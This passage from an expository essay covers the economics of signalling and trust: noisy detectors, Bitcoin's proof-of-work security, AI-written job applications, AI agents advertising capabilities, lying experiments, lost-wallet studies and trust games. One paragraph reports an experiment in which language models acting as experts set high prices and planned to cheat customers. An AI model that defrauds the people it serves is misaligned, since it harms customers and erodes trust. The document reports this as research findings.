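| 10 | 20% | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 20% | 89% | 13% |
| 40 | 20% | 59% | 22% |

The pattern is the same as with forged banknotes, except that expensive attention also hurts sellers of good products. At a cost of 40 per bit, they lose two sales in five.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Receivers can also use a detector, such as a spam filter, that warns them when a message looks deceptive. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied how senders respond to a detector that makes mistakes. Their main example is a company that defends its network with honeypots, decoy computers meant to waste an attacker's time. The company can make a decoy look busy or a real computer look idle. The attacker wants to attack only real computers, and may notice signs that the company has faked the activity.

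In the model, the company loses nothing by lying and gains whenever the attacker guesses wrong. The table shows three detectors, assuming that half the computers are decoys and that both kinds of mistake harm the attacker equally. For each detector, the share of false messages caught is 60 percentage points higher than the share of true messages wrongly flagged.

| False messages flagged | True messages flagged | Messages that are true | Attacker's correct decisions |
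|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that detectors encourage honesty when they flag aggressively and lying when they flag cautiously. This is because the sender in their model wants the receiver to be wrong. If the detector often flags true messages, the sender can tell the truth and hope that a false alarm makes the receiver doubt it. An ordinary seller wants buyers to believe good news and would gain nothing from a false alarm, so the result may not apply to markets.

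The extra honesty doesn't help the attacker either. The aggressive and cautious detectors both lead to the right decision 75 per cent of the time, although three times as many messages are true with the aggressive one. The attacker does best with the detector in the middle row, which makes both kinds of error equally often.

A better detector can even help the deceiver. If only one in ten of a company's computers is a decoy, an attacker with a poor detector ignores the detector and attacks everything, while an attacker with a good one heeds its warnings and sometimes withdraws from a real computer after a false alarm. The company is better off with the second attacker, because losing a real computer hurts it far more than failing to fool an attacker with a decoy.

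### Trust as a score

Engineers have also used bits to score how far one device in a network should trust another. Yan Sun and colleagues proposed such a score in 2006, based on the probability p that a device will do what it should. The uncertainty about its behaviour, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a device behaves well with probability p, its score is 1 − H(p) when p is at least one half and H(p) − 1 when p is lower, where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether it will behave well. A device that is 90 per cent reliable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it scores 0.53. A device that is 99 per cent reliable scores 0.92, and one that behaves well half the time scores zero. One that behaves well only 10 per cent of the time scores −0.53, because it is as predictable as the 90 per cent device but usually behaves badly.

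The score leaves out what the receiver has at stake. By Coleman's rule, a receiver who would gain 20 from a true claim and lose 80 on a false one should trust a party who is 90 per cent reliable. If the loss were 400, the party would have to be more than 95 per cent reliable. The score for a party who is 90 per cent reliable is 0.53 in both cases, whether that figure comes from ten past dealings or ten thousand. The score also leaves out what the other party could gain by cheating this time, and someone with a perfect record in small deals may have been waiting to cheat in a large one.

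### Trust bought with computation

Signatures cannot stop someone from spending the same money twice. A bank prevents this by keeping the accounts, but Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted a currency that didn't depend on any trusted party. In 2008, Nakamoto published a solution that used proof of work.

Computers called miners compete to add blocks of one or two thousand payments to Bitcoin's public record, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. Each miner tries random strings of characters until one of them, combined with the block's data, makes SHA-256 produce a number that starts with enough zeros. One block in January 2024 had 19 zeros in hexadecimal, which a single try would produce about once in 75 billion trillion attempts. Other miners can check the winning string with very little computation. The winner earns new bitcoins and fees. If there are competing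 versions of the record, everyone accepts the one that required the most computation.

Voting by computing work defeats Sybil attacks, because a miner gains nothing by posing as many miners. But a miner with more computing power than all the others combined can rewrite the record. Such an attacker could pay for goods in bitcoin, wait for them to arrive, and then publish a longer version of the record that omits the payment.

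The core of Budish's argument, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025, is a limit on what this kind of trust can protect. Miners join until their combined cost per block equals the reward, p. If an attack costs m times what honest miners spend on one block, and would bring in V, it is unprofitable only if:

p > V/m

In Budish's main example, the attacker makes payments for an hour and sellers wait another hour before releasing the goods. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for 14 blocks on average, so m is 20. The reward for each block must then exceed 5 per cent of the value of an attack. With a new block every ten minutes, the rewards over a year must exceed about 2,600 times the value of an attack.

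| Value of a successful attack | Bits needed if each guess costs $1 | Yearly cost of proof of work | Yearly cost if attackers also lose their equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 thousand | 10 | $2.6 million | $1 thousand |
| $1 million | 20 | $2.6 billion | $1 million |
| $1 billion | 30 | $2.6 trillion | $1 billion |

Secret codes take honest users little computation because they already know the secret that a forger has to search for. Honest miners have to do the same search as an attacker, so their costs rise in proportion to what an attacker could gain. Protecting a payment system that relies on mining against a $40 billion attack would take the world's entire yearly output. Ordinary payment systems also rely on the threat of prison, which costs little when nobody commits the crime. Police, prisons and courts cost the United States about $300 billion a year, and they protect far more than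 payments.

An attack may cost even less, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks in the new record. Budish proved that these rewards would cover the whole cost if the attacker mined as efficiently as everyone else and the currency kept its value, though he considers this case unrealistic.

Miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years, which by this formula would protect Bitcoin only against attacks worth up to $5 million. Yet by mid-2024 nobody had carried out a majority attack on it, although attackers had taken $18.6 million from a smaller offshoot, Bitcoin Gold, in 2018. Budish attributes this to miners' use of chips that can do nothing else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would become worthless, and he estimates that all the chips in use are worth about $12.5 billion. This potential loss makes protection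 about 2,500 times cheaper. However, it deters attackers only if an attack would destroy confidence in Bitcoin, and that fragility would attract people who profit from its collapse. Anyone who had bet on a fall in Bitcoin's price could gain by attacking it, and traders held about $24 billion of Bitcoin futures on the main cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024.

### Replies to Budish

Some critics told Budish that Bitcoin's users would notice an attack and agree to restore the old record, or that the courts would recover the money. He accepts that either might work, but both bring back the trusted people and laws that Bitcoin was meant to replace. Others pointed out that a victim could buy enough computing power to reverse the attack, but then every large user would have to be ready to outspend an attacker at short notice.

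Putting more payments in each block is a more promising reply. Protection against a $1 billion attack costs $25,000 per payment with 2,000 payments in a block, but only $25 with two million. The saving lasts only if attackers can't steal more from a busier system. Miners could also do work that is useful in itself, such as running AI models for paying customers. The model in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) implies that the cost of a majority attack would still be proportional to the block reward once prices have adjusted, even though an attacker could sell the results.

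Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, stopped using proof of work in 2022. Its participants now put down deposits, and the holders of at least two-thirds of the deposited money must sign each block. To spend the same money twice, an attacker needs two conflicting blocks, so the holders of at least a third of the deposited money must have signed both. Those signatures prove the cheating, so the system can destroy the cheaters' deposits. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, in *The economic limits of permissionless consensus*, studied when a system can punish attackers this way without harming honest users. This is possible if messages between computers always arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the deposits. An attacker with a larger share can withdraw the money before the punishment takes effect.

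Leshno, Shi and Pass (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, design an open system that they argue is economically secure. They say it needs neither costly rewards for miners nor much energy, and that its security depends on the community of users. Budish discusses an earlier design by the same three researchers, which prevents double spending by halting when it finds conflicting payments. It cannot resume until someone outside the system restarts it, and Budish asks what the open network adds if users must trust that person anyway.

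## What happened when written applications became cheap to fake

Bitcoin miners have to use computing power before anyone accepts their blocks. Job applicants used to put in similar effort, although nobody designed the requirement. A letter tailored to a particular job took time to write, so employers could treat it as a sign that the applicant had read the advertisement and understood the work. From late 2022, ChatGPT and other large language models, programs that write text on request, could produce such a letter in seconds. Economists have used this change to test signalling theory.

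### Proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire remote workers for short jobs. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well proposals fitted the jobs. It scored each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the goal of the task. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and applicants scored zero on them if they had pasted in an earlier proposal and changed less than 4 per cent of it. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. Galdin and Silbert also used the website's click records to measure the time between opening an advertisement and applying. Before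 ChatGPT, applicants took about a minute and a half on average.

Before ChatGPT, even this small effort was informative, because applicants who took longer wrote better-fitting proposals, and those with better-fitting proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. The table compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. The later figures for scores, prices and ratings come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

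| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of being hired for 3 more points | 30–40% | about 10% |
| Does the score predict a five-star finish? | Yes | No |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average. Applicants who spent longer on these proposals scored lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort. Scores varied more than before, so proposals had not all become alike, but employers gave the differences less weight. Employers' response to price hardly changed, which suggests that they had lost faith in proposals rather than simply become less careful.

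A minute's work could separate good applicants from bad ones because a better proposal brought so little expected gain. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied other jobs on the same website and found that only about 0.6 per cent of applications led to an offer. Before the AI tool, improving a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation raised that chance by about 0.1 percentage points. On a $100 job, that increase is worth at most 10 cents, so a minute of extra work could easily put off an applicant who found the job hard to understand.

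### Employers turn to work histories

The website launched its AI tool on 19 April 2023. The tool wrote a proposal in one click and was included in memberships costing $8.95 a month or more. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million applications from the eight months around the launch. They measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job advertisement by the overlap in important words between the two.

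Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and applicants who had written the least tailored proposals gained the most. In Spence's terms, the cost of the signal fell for everyone, but it fell most for the people the signal was supposed to deter.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's market, applicants who wrote their own proposals received less credit because employers could not tell them apart from the rest. For proposals written without the tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 per cent, though some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT instead. The response to tailoring fell by about half among employers who had hired on the website before and by just over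 a quarter among those who had not.

The link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, also grew 22 per cent stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers. Employers may have paid more attention to work histories, but the website lists applicants in order of reputation, so employers who faced more applications and stopped reading sooner would produce the same pattern. The link between reputation and job offers did not change.

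Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the total number of interviews, hires or completed jobs over the five months after the launch. They call this result preliminary. Employers may have chosen different people, which these totals don't measure.

### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate who gets hired when proposals convey nothing. In it, as in Spence's job-market model, more able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without proposals, so that employers saw only prices, reputations and other facts about the applicants. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 per cent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

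The effect also depends on the lowest pay a worker would accept. The table shows the simulated change in hiring for four groups.

| | Cheapest fifth of workers | Most expensive fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

More able workers tend to need higher pay, so cheaper rivals undercut them once they cannot show their ability. The average winning price falls from $108 to $103. Employers are about as well off as before, because lower prices make up for less able workers. Workers' gains from using the website fall by about 4 per cent, and the total gain to both sides falls by 1 per cent.

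These figures describe an extreme case, because the simulation removes proposals altogether, while employers in 2024 still gave some weight to better ones. Galdin and Silbert also inferred ability from workers' prices and effort rather than observing it. In the actual data, the average winning price fell by about 5 per cent after ChatGPT's release, as in the simulation, but applications per job also doubled, which could have pushed prices down by itself.

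The simulation also implies that work histories are a poor substitute for proposals, because reputation and other visible facts explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Yet in the same data, workers with higher reputation scores were more likely to earn five stars than workers with equally good proposals. In the model, ability is specific to each job, so a good history may show that someone is reliable without showing that they suit the task.

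Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied Upwork, a similar website. They found that after ChatGPT's release, in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, clients' choices depended less on the skills and experience in workers' profiles and more on their hourly rates. Clients may have stopped believing the profiles, but they may also have needed less skill from workers because AI could do part of the work.

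### When AI makes a pitch more informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that whether AI makes writing less informative depends on who gains more from it, experts or novices. In the paper's model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's expertise, effort, random noise and, if AI is available, a boost that differs between senders.

In the model's illustrative example, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, reading a pitch removes half of the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's expertise. With AI, it removes a share of (1 + C)²/(4 + 2C), where C is the covariance between expertise and the boost. C is positive if experts gain more than novices.

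| Who gains more from AI | C | Uncertainty that a pitch removes |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% |
| Experts | 0.62 | 50% |
| Experts, by more | 1 | 67% |

AI can do harm even when it helps novices no more than experts, because the receiver doesn't know how much it helped each sender. AI makes pitches more informative only if it helps experts considerably more than novices.

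Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 senders and 801 receivers recruited online. Senders wrote job applications or pitches for start-up funding, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each one unaided and then again with ChatGPT. Receivers with hiring or investing experience judged how likely each sender was to be an expert, and the experimenters told them which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

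Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in screening errors at 4 to 9 per cent. The upper figure comes from proportional changes in squared errors, but the average squared error rose by only about 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that receivers became less certain. Their average bid for other evidence, such as a background check, also rose from $37.27 to $39.37. Their average estimate of the chance that someone was an expert was 45 per cent with or without ChatGPT.

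Among senders from countries where English is not a main language, ChatGPT made screening more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts in this group knew the English terms of their trade and could guide ChatGPT better than novices could. This supports the model's main point, though the effect may differ with today's much stronger AI systems, which need less guidance.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues describe a spring 2024 experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities and recruiters from four large companies. The students had an hour to write a cover letter, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, rated the ChatGPT group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, with the largest gains among weaker applicants, but were no more likely to want to interview the writers.

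ChatGPT improved the letters' introductions and conclusions, but recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. Students repeatedly asked it for help with the motivation section, with little success. It removed 39 per cent of grammatical errors but made the text harder to read by using longer words. The students used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so newer systems may well now write the parts of the letter that still helped recruiters judge applicants in 2024.

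In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters and did no better than chance at identifying which writers had used ChatGPT. When told, they gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it and were more likely to invite their writers to interview. A reliable label therefore restores some of the signal, but only if somebody can check how each applicant wrote the letter. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also fitted a model of hiring to their results and estimated that AI-assisted letters cause an economic loss of up to 0.8 per cent. Like Galdin and Silbert's figure, this one is simulated.

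### Sellers who choose whom to help

Applicants usually get their AI from a company that decides what to offer and how much to charge. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models that company's choices. In the model, strong and weak applicants produce written applications, AI saves the weak ones more effort, and employers cannot see who used it.

Suppose passing as a strong applicant is worth 30. The costs in the table are invented and include the price of the AI, assuming that AI companies compete until they charge only their costs.

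| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak applicant's cost per unit of quality | 4 | 1.5 |
| Strong applicant's cost per unit of quality | 2 | 1.3 |
| Quality needed to keep weak applicants from copying | 7.5 | 20 |
| What a strong applicant spends | 15 | 26 |

AI lowers the cost of each unit of quality for both groups, but strong applicants spend more overall because they have to produce almost three times as much quality to stand out. This follows from the earlier formula, in which truthful senders spend the premium times a/b, because AI has raised a/b from 0.5 to 0.87. Employers can still tell exactly who is strong, so a study that measured only hiring accuracy would miss the added cost to strong applicants.

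When only one company sells AI writing help, employers may learn less from applications. If the company sets its fees so that mainly weak applicants buy its help, those applicants can match what strong applicants write on their own. A strong applicant could still stand out by writing something far better, but if that takes more effort than the recognition is worth, both groups send applications of the same quality.

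Employers can respond with tests that AI helps with less, such as a supervised work trial. If the trial costs a weak applicant 10 of the 30 they would gain by copying a strong one, the written application has to offset only the remaining 20. The quality needed to deter copying then falls from 20 to 13.3, and strong applicants buy a third less AI help. Once the trial costs a weak applicant 30, it deters copying by itself and the written application no longer matters. Vaccari shows that a single AI company may respond to more testing by selling to weak applicants instead, which can leave the employer knowing less about applicants than before.

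Nobody has yet tested this prediction. It assumes that a company designs and prices its AI with applicants' signalling in mind, which fits a tool built into a job website better than a general chatbot. Vaccari also finds that competition between companies with the same technology keeps applicants distinguishable, so the prediction applies only to markets without such competition.

### Must checking stay expensive?

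A pessimistic view of AI in the wider economy is that the cost of producing work falls quickly as AI improves, while checking it still takes people's time and experience. Companies then have a reason to use unchecked work, especially if others bear part of the cost of mistakes. The shortage of checkers may also grow, because companies that replace junior staff with AI train fewer future experts.

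In the inspection game, such a race would force receivers to check more claims. Suppose a successful lie brings in 10, a liar who is caught loses 40, and making the fake costs 5 either way. A lie then gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 45 if it is caught, so receivers have to check 10 per cent of claims to keep lying from being profitable. If AI makes the fake free, they have to check 20 per cent. If the number of claims also doubles, they have to do four times as many checks. The false-claim rate stays the same, as it did when the penalty changed, but if receivers don't have time for the extra checks, lying becomes profitable for everyone.

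Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have run short of time to consider applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate from click records that after ChatGPT's release, the number of applications employers considered per job rose from about 12 to 17, while the number they received rose from 29 to 63.

AI can also do some of the reading. Galdin and Silbert's language model graded about 1.6 million proposals, and in a small sample its scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other. But automated reading is of limited use when the proposals no longer predict who will do the job well. A similar problem arose when banknotes became cheaper to copy, and adding a feature that was easy to check and hard to copy helped.

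To help employers check job applicants, AI would have to lower the cost of collecting evidence that applicants cannot easily fake, such as answers in a live conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Chicago and Erasmus University Rotterdam randomly assigned 67,000 job seekers to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. According to Bloomberg Law, the results look bad for human recruiters. If AI can interview thousands of people as well as recruiters can, this kind of checking could become cheaper. However, the article gives no costs, and applicants may learn to use AI in interviews too.

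As an alternative, Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring people for short trial jobs and judging their work. AI makes this cheaper only where it can judge the results, and applicants may use AI to do the trial. That matters less if the employer is happy for them to use AI in the job itself.

### When AI agents trade with each other

AI systems can also be the senders and receivers. Programs called AI agents now pass tasks to other agents, which advertise their skills in public directories. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that these advertisements list what an agent can do but not how often it succeeds. An unreliable agent can therefore publish the same advertisement as a reliable one, and a company that pays to make its agent reliable earns nothing extra.

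Errors also build up when agents pass work along. If each of three agents in a chain is right 85 per cent of the time, the final result is right only about 61 per cent of the time. Mittal's remedies are familiar, including test tasks with known answers, repeatable third-party evaluations and records of past results. Honest advertising is worthwhile if an overclaiming agent would lose more through these checks than it gained. The argument is theoretical. Unlike the car owner in Akerlof's market, who knows the car's faults, the company behind an agent may have to test it before making an honest claim, because an agent can be wrong without showing any doubt.

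*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei 2025) reports experiments on markets for expert services, where customers cannot judge what they need. Each of four customers had either a big or a small problem, with equal chances, and could choose among four experts. A customer earned 10 if the problem was solved and 1.6 for staying out of the market. A major treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a minor one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. An expert could charge for the major treatment and provide the minor one.

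Even selfish players should be able to trade here. If experts charge 3 and always provide the minor treatment, a customer gets 5 on average and keeps 2, which is more than the 1.6 from not trading. Yet when language models played both roles, no trades succeeded unless a liability rule forced experts to solve the customer's problem. The AI experts set high prices and planned to cheat, and the AI customers stayed away. Without such a rule, human players did much better than the AI agents, because some human experts were honest and customers were more willing to trust them.

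The liability rule made the human markets more efficient, but letting customers see which treatment they had received did not. These customers still did not know whether they had needed the treatment.

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goals. Many chose a goal that favoured the total gain over their own profit. When customers could see the chosen goals, they went to these experts, and the market became more efficient than one with only human experts. When the goals were hidden, the improvement disappeared. The experiment guaranteed that the AI followed the displayed goals, and customers outside the experiment would need some way to check that.

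## Honesty that incentives do not explain

Some of the human experts in Erlei's markets treated customers honestly even though cheating paid better. Most of the models so far explain honesty by penalties, forgery costs or lost trade. To test whether people also dislike lying for its own sake, experimenters remove those incentives. If a lie is free and undetectable, a sender who cares only about money should always tell the most profitable one.

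### Lies that nobody can detect

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) paired students anonymously as sender and receiver. The sender saw how two options would divide some money and sent a message saying which one would pay the receiver more. The receiver then chose an option, without learning what the other would have paid. Receivers followed the message 78 per cent of the time, so a lie usually worked. In a comparison game, one student chose the division for both, without sending a message.

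| Sender's gain from the selfish option | Other student's loss | Senders who lied to get it | Students who chose it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Gneezy found that many students who would take money from a stranger would not lie to get it, and that students lied less when the lie did more harm. He describes senders as selfish but sensitive to what their lies cost the other side. Kartik's lying cost leaves out this harm because it depends only on the size of the exaggeration. The evidence on harm is mixed, though, since Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera's players lied just as much when a bystander paid for it. *The Aversion to Lying* (Lundquist et al., 2009) gives Kartik's assumption more support. In that study, sellers wrote messages to buyers about their own skill, and their aversion to lying grew with the size of the lie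 and the strength of the promise.

Experimenters can study lies they can't detect by having people roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for a higher one. No single report proves anything, but a group that reports far too many high numbers must include liars. *People don't lie as much as they could, study finds* (Hathaway, 2016) describes a version with about 100 students in each of 23 countries. The payment rose with each number from one to five, and a six paid nothing. Students were more honest in countries with established and enforced rules, but even where corruption was common, most did not lie as much as they could.

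*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies in which people privately observed an outcome, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. The studies had 44,390 participants in 47 countries. If a die pays $1 to $6, honest players earn $3.50 on average and players who always claim a six earn $6. The average report in the studies was equivalent to about $4.09, so players gave up roughly three-quarters of what lying could have earned them. Some people told smaller lies than they could have, so this figure is not the share who were honest. In almost every experiment with six outcomes, people reported the second-highest one more often than chance would predict.

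Raising the stakes made almost no difference to how much people lied, although the most that a lie could earn ranged from a few cents to $50. People who made many reports lied less. In most of the studies the money came from the experimenters, but behaviour was very similar in the dozen or so in which it came from another participant.

### Being honest and looking honest

The simplest explanation is a fixed dislike of lying, and Abeler and colleagues tested it against a range of other explanations. In one experiment, people drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope and reported its value. When one chip in ten was worth £10, an estimated 39 per cent of those who drew £4 claimed £10. When six chips in ten were worth £10, 67 per cent did. The lie and the gain were the same in both cases, so a fixed dislike of lying cannot explain the difference, but a claim of £10 looks less suspicious when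 most people draw £10.

In another experiment, some people drew a number on a computer and then took that many £1 coins from an envelope on their desk. The experimenters could later compare the coins taken with the number drawn, but could not tell who had sat at which desk. These people exaggerated much less than people whose draw was private, although nobody could punish either group. Expecting others to lie does not seem to make people lie more. When the experimenters led one group to expect many more false reports than another, the two groups claimed £10 at about the same rate.

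Only two of the models passed every test, and in both, people want to be honest and to look honest. In an illustrative version, people roll a die and are paid the number they report, from 1 to 6, and any lie costs them 3. Each person also loses the share of liars among those making the same claim, multiplied by a number up to 12 that is higher for people who care more about their reputation. In equilibrium, 37 per cent of people claiming a six are lying, as are 15 per cent of those claiming a five.

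Someone who rolls a one and claims a six gains 5, but loses 3 for lying and 0.37 times their concern for reputation. Claiming a six is the best choice for people whose concern is below about 4.5. Those with a concern between 4.5 and 6.7 prefer to claim a five, which pays less but arouses less suspicion, and the rest tell the truth. If concern for reputation is spread evenly from 0 to 12, about 38 per cent of people who roll a one claim a six, 18 per cent claim a five and 44 per cent are honest. Nobody who rolls a three or more lies, because they would gain at most 3, which only matches the cost of lying before any loss of reputation.

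With the parameter values that Abeler and colleagues chose to fit the die experiments, the model correctly predicts that lying becomes more common when more chips have a high value, but it underestimates how much people lied. When one chip in ten was worth £10, 55 per cent of people reported the low value, whereas the model's two equilibria predict 68 or 80 per cent.

### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know that someone is studying them. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues avoided this by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant gave each one to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office, said that someone must have lost it, and left in a hurry. The wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address.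 Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The researchers also tried a larger sum in the United States, Britain and Poland.

| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
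| $94.15 | 72% |

For at least 11 employees in 100, then, the discomfort of keeping the wallet rose by more than the extra $80.70 they could have pocketed. Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this. Security cameras, witnesses and stricter American laws on lost property did not account for the pattern. Employees who reported wallets did not keep the cash either, since the wallets the researchers collected still held over 98 per cent of the money.

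Cohn and colleagues propose two motives. One is concern for the owner, which they tested by leaving out the key, which is valuable only to the owner. The share of wallets that employees reported was 9.2 percentage points lower without the key. The other motive is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, while the key made no reliable difference. The evidence for this second motive is weaker than for the first because it comes from answers about an imagined wallet.

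Most people did not expect the result. On average, a group of 299 people predicted that reporting would fall from 73 per cent for an empty wallet to 55 per cent for the fullest, and 279 leading academic economists predicted a small fall, from 69 to 66 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the economists correctly predicted a rise. However, the people who received the wallets were at work, where handling lost property may be part of the job. As Scientific American pointed out, the results do not show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street.

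### Trusting strangers

If many people are honest without incentives, strangers can reasonably trust them. The standard test is the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. One player receives $10 and can send any part of it to an anonymous player in another room. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player can return any amount. If both care only about money, the second player keeps everything and the first, expecting this, sends nothing.

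In the first round of experiments, 30 of the 32 first players sent something. The average first player sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, a small loss. Johnson and Mislin combined 162 versions of the game in 2011 and found that first players sent about half of their money. Figures collected by Abeler and colleagues show that second players return about 38 cents of each dollar they could keep, so a first player who sends $5 can expect about $5.70 back. That is a small reward for the risk, so expected profit alone is unlikely to explain why people send so much. Some of it is probably generosity, since people give away 28 cents of each dollar in experiments where the other player can return nothing.

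Surveys are a cheaper way to measure trust. Most ask whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The answers are hard to interpret because they mix expectations about others with willingness to take risks, and because "most people" may mean neighbours to one person and foreigners to another. In 2000, Glaeser and colleagues compared Harvard students' answers with their behaviour in a trust game. Students who said people could be trusted did not send more money, but they returned more. In 2003, Fehr and colleagues found the opposite in a German sample.

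Asking people whether others can be trusted works better for comparing countries. Using the wallet data, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues found that employees reported more wallets in countries where more people said yes. Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent, and most of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for national income.

### Trust, growth and trade

A 1997 study by Knack and Keefer compared 29 market economies. Economies grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster where the share of people who said most others could be trusted was 10 percentage points higher. Over 20 years, a country growing at 2.8 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent would become about 17 per cent richer.

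It is difficult to say whether trust makes countries richer or the reverse. Prosperity may make people more trusting, because a rich person can better afford to be cheated. Effective courts may also raise both growth and trust by making fraud expensive, in which case trust would result from the cost of falsehood and not be a separate cause of growth. Knack and Keefer tried to isolate the effect of trust by using ethnic homogeneity and the share of students who studied law, which are correlated with trust and which they assumed affect growth only through it. That assumption is doubtful, since other economists have argued that a surplus of lawyers slows growth directly.

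Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales partly avoided this problem in 2009 by studying pairs of European countries. They used surveys that asked people how much they trusted the citizens of each other country. This let them compare, for example, how much the French and the Danes trusted the British, whose courts are the same for both. Lower trust went with less trade and investment, and the link was stronger for goods whose quality is harder to judge. Because trade may also create trust, they used older influences on trust, such as shared religion and physical resemblance between populations. But people who share a religion may also want to buy similar things, so the study is good evidence that trust and trade are linked but does not prove that trust is the cause.

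In a 2010 study, Algan and Cahuc studied trust among the descendants of immigrants to the United States. The descendants' trust partly reflects what their ancestors brought with them, so recent growth in the ancestors' home countries cannot have caused it. Changes in this inherited trust helped to explain changes in those countries' incomes over the twentieth century. On this evidence, trust has some effect of its own on income, although the size of that effect is uncertain.

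### Is a calculated risk trust?

Coleman describes a manager at Hambros who advanced £200,000 to a shipowner on the basis of a telephone call. In his account, the manager trusted the shipowner and was also making a good bet. Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, objected that the bet is enough to explain the loan. Hambros knew the shipowner well and was best placed to get his future business, so calling the decision trust adds nothing and wrongly suggests another motive. Williamson called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms" and kept the word "trust" for close personal relationships, in which people forgive lapses, treat the relationship as a whole and do not monitor each other.

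Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts much of this but separates what trust is from why people trust. Cohen defines trusting someone as relying on their commitment. A firm that gives up the protection of a contract is betting if it does so because its partner stands to profit from the deal anyway, and trusting if it relies on its partner's commitment, even if it weighed the risks first. The two cases look the same from outside, so data on who checked cannot settle the dispute. Reich-Graefe (2014), in *Calculative trust*, disagrees with Williamson and argues that trust is inescapably calculative.

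The political scientist Russell Hardin tried to find a middle way. In a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by InterPARES Trust, he says that I trust you because you value our relationship and therefore "encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This describes the eBay dealer, the Maghribi agent and the friend who repays a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives a counterexample. A sexist employer treats his female employees well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His interest in the relationship makes him reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Hardin's view also does little to explain why someone who rolls a die in private would truthfully report a one, since no relationship depends on the answer.

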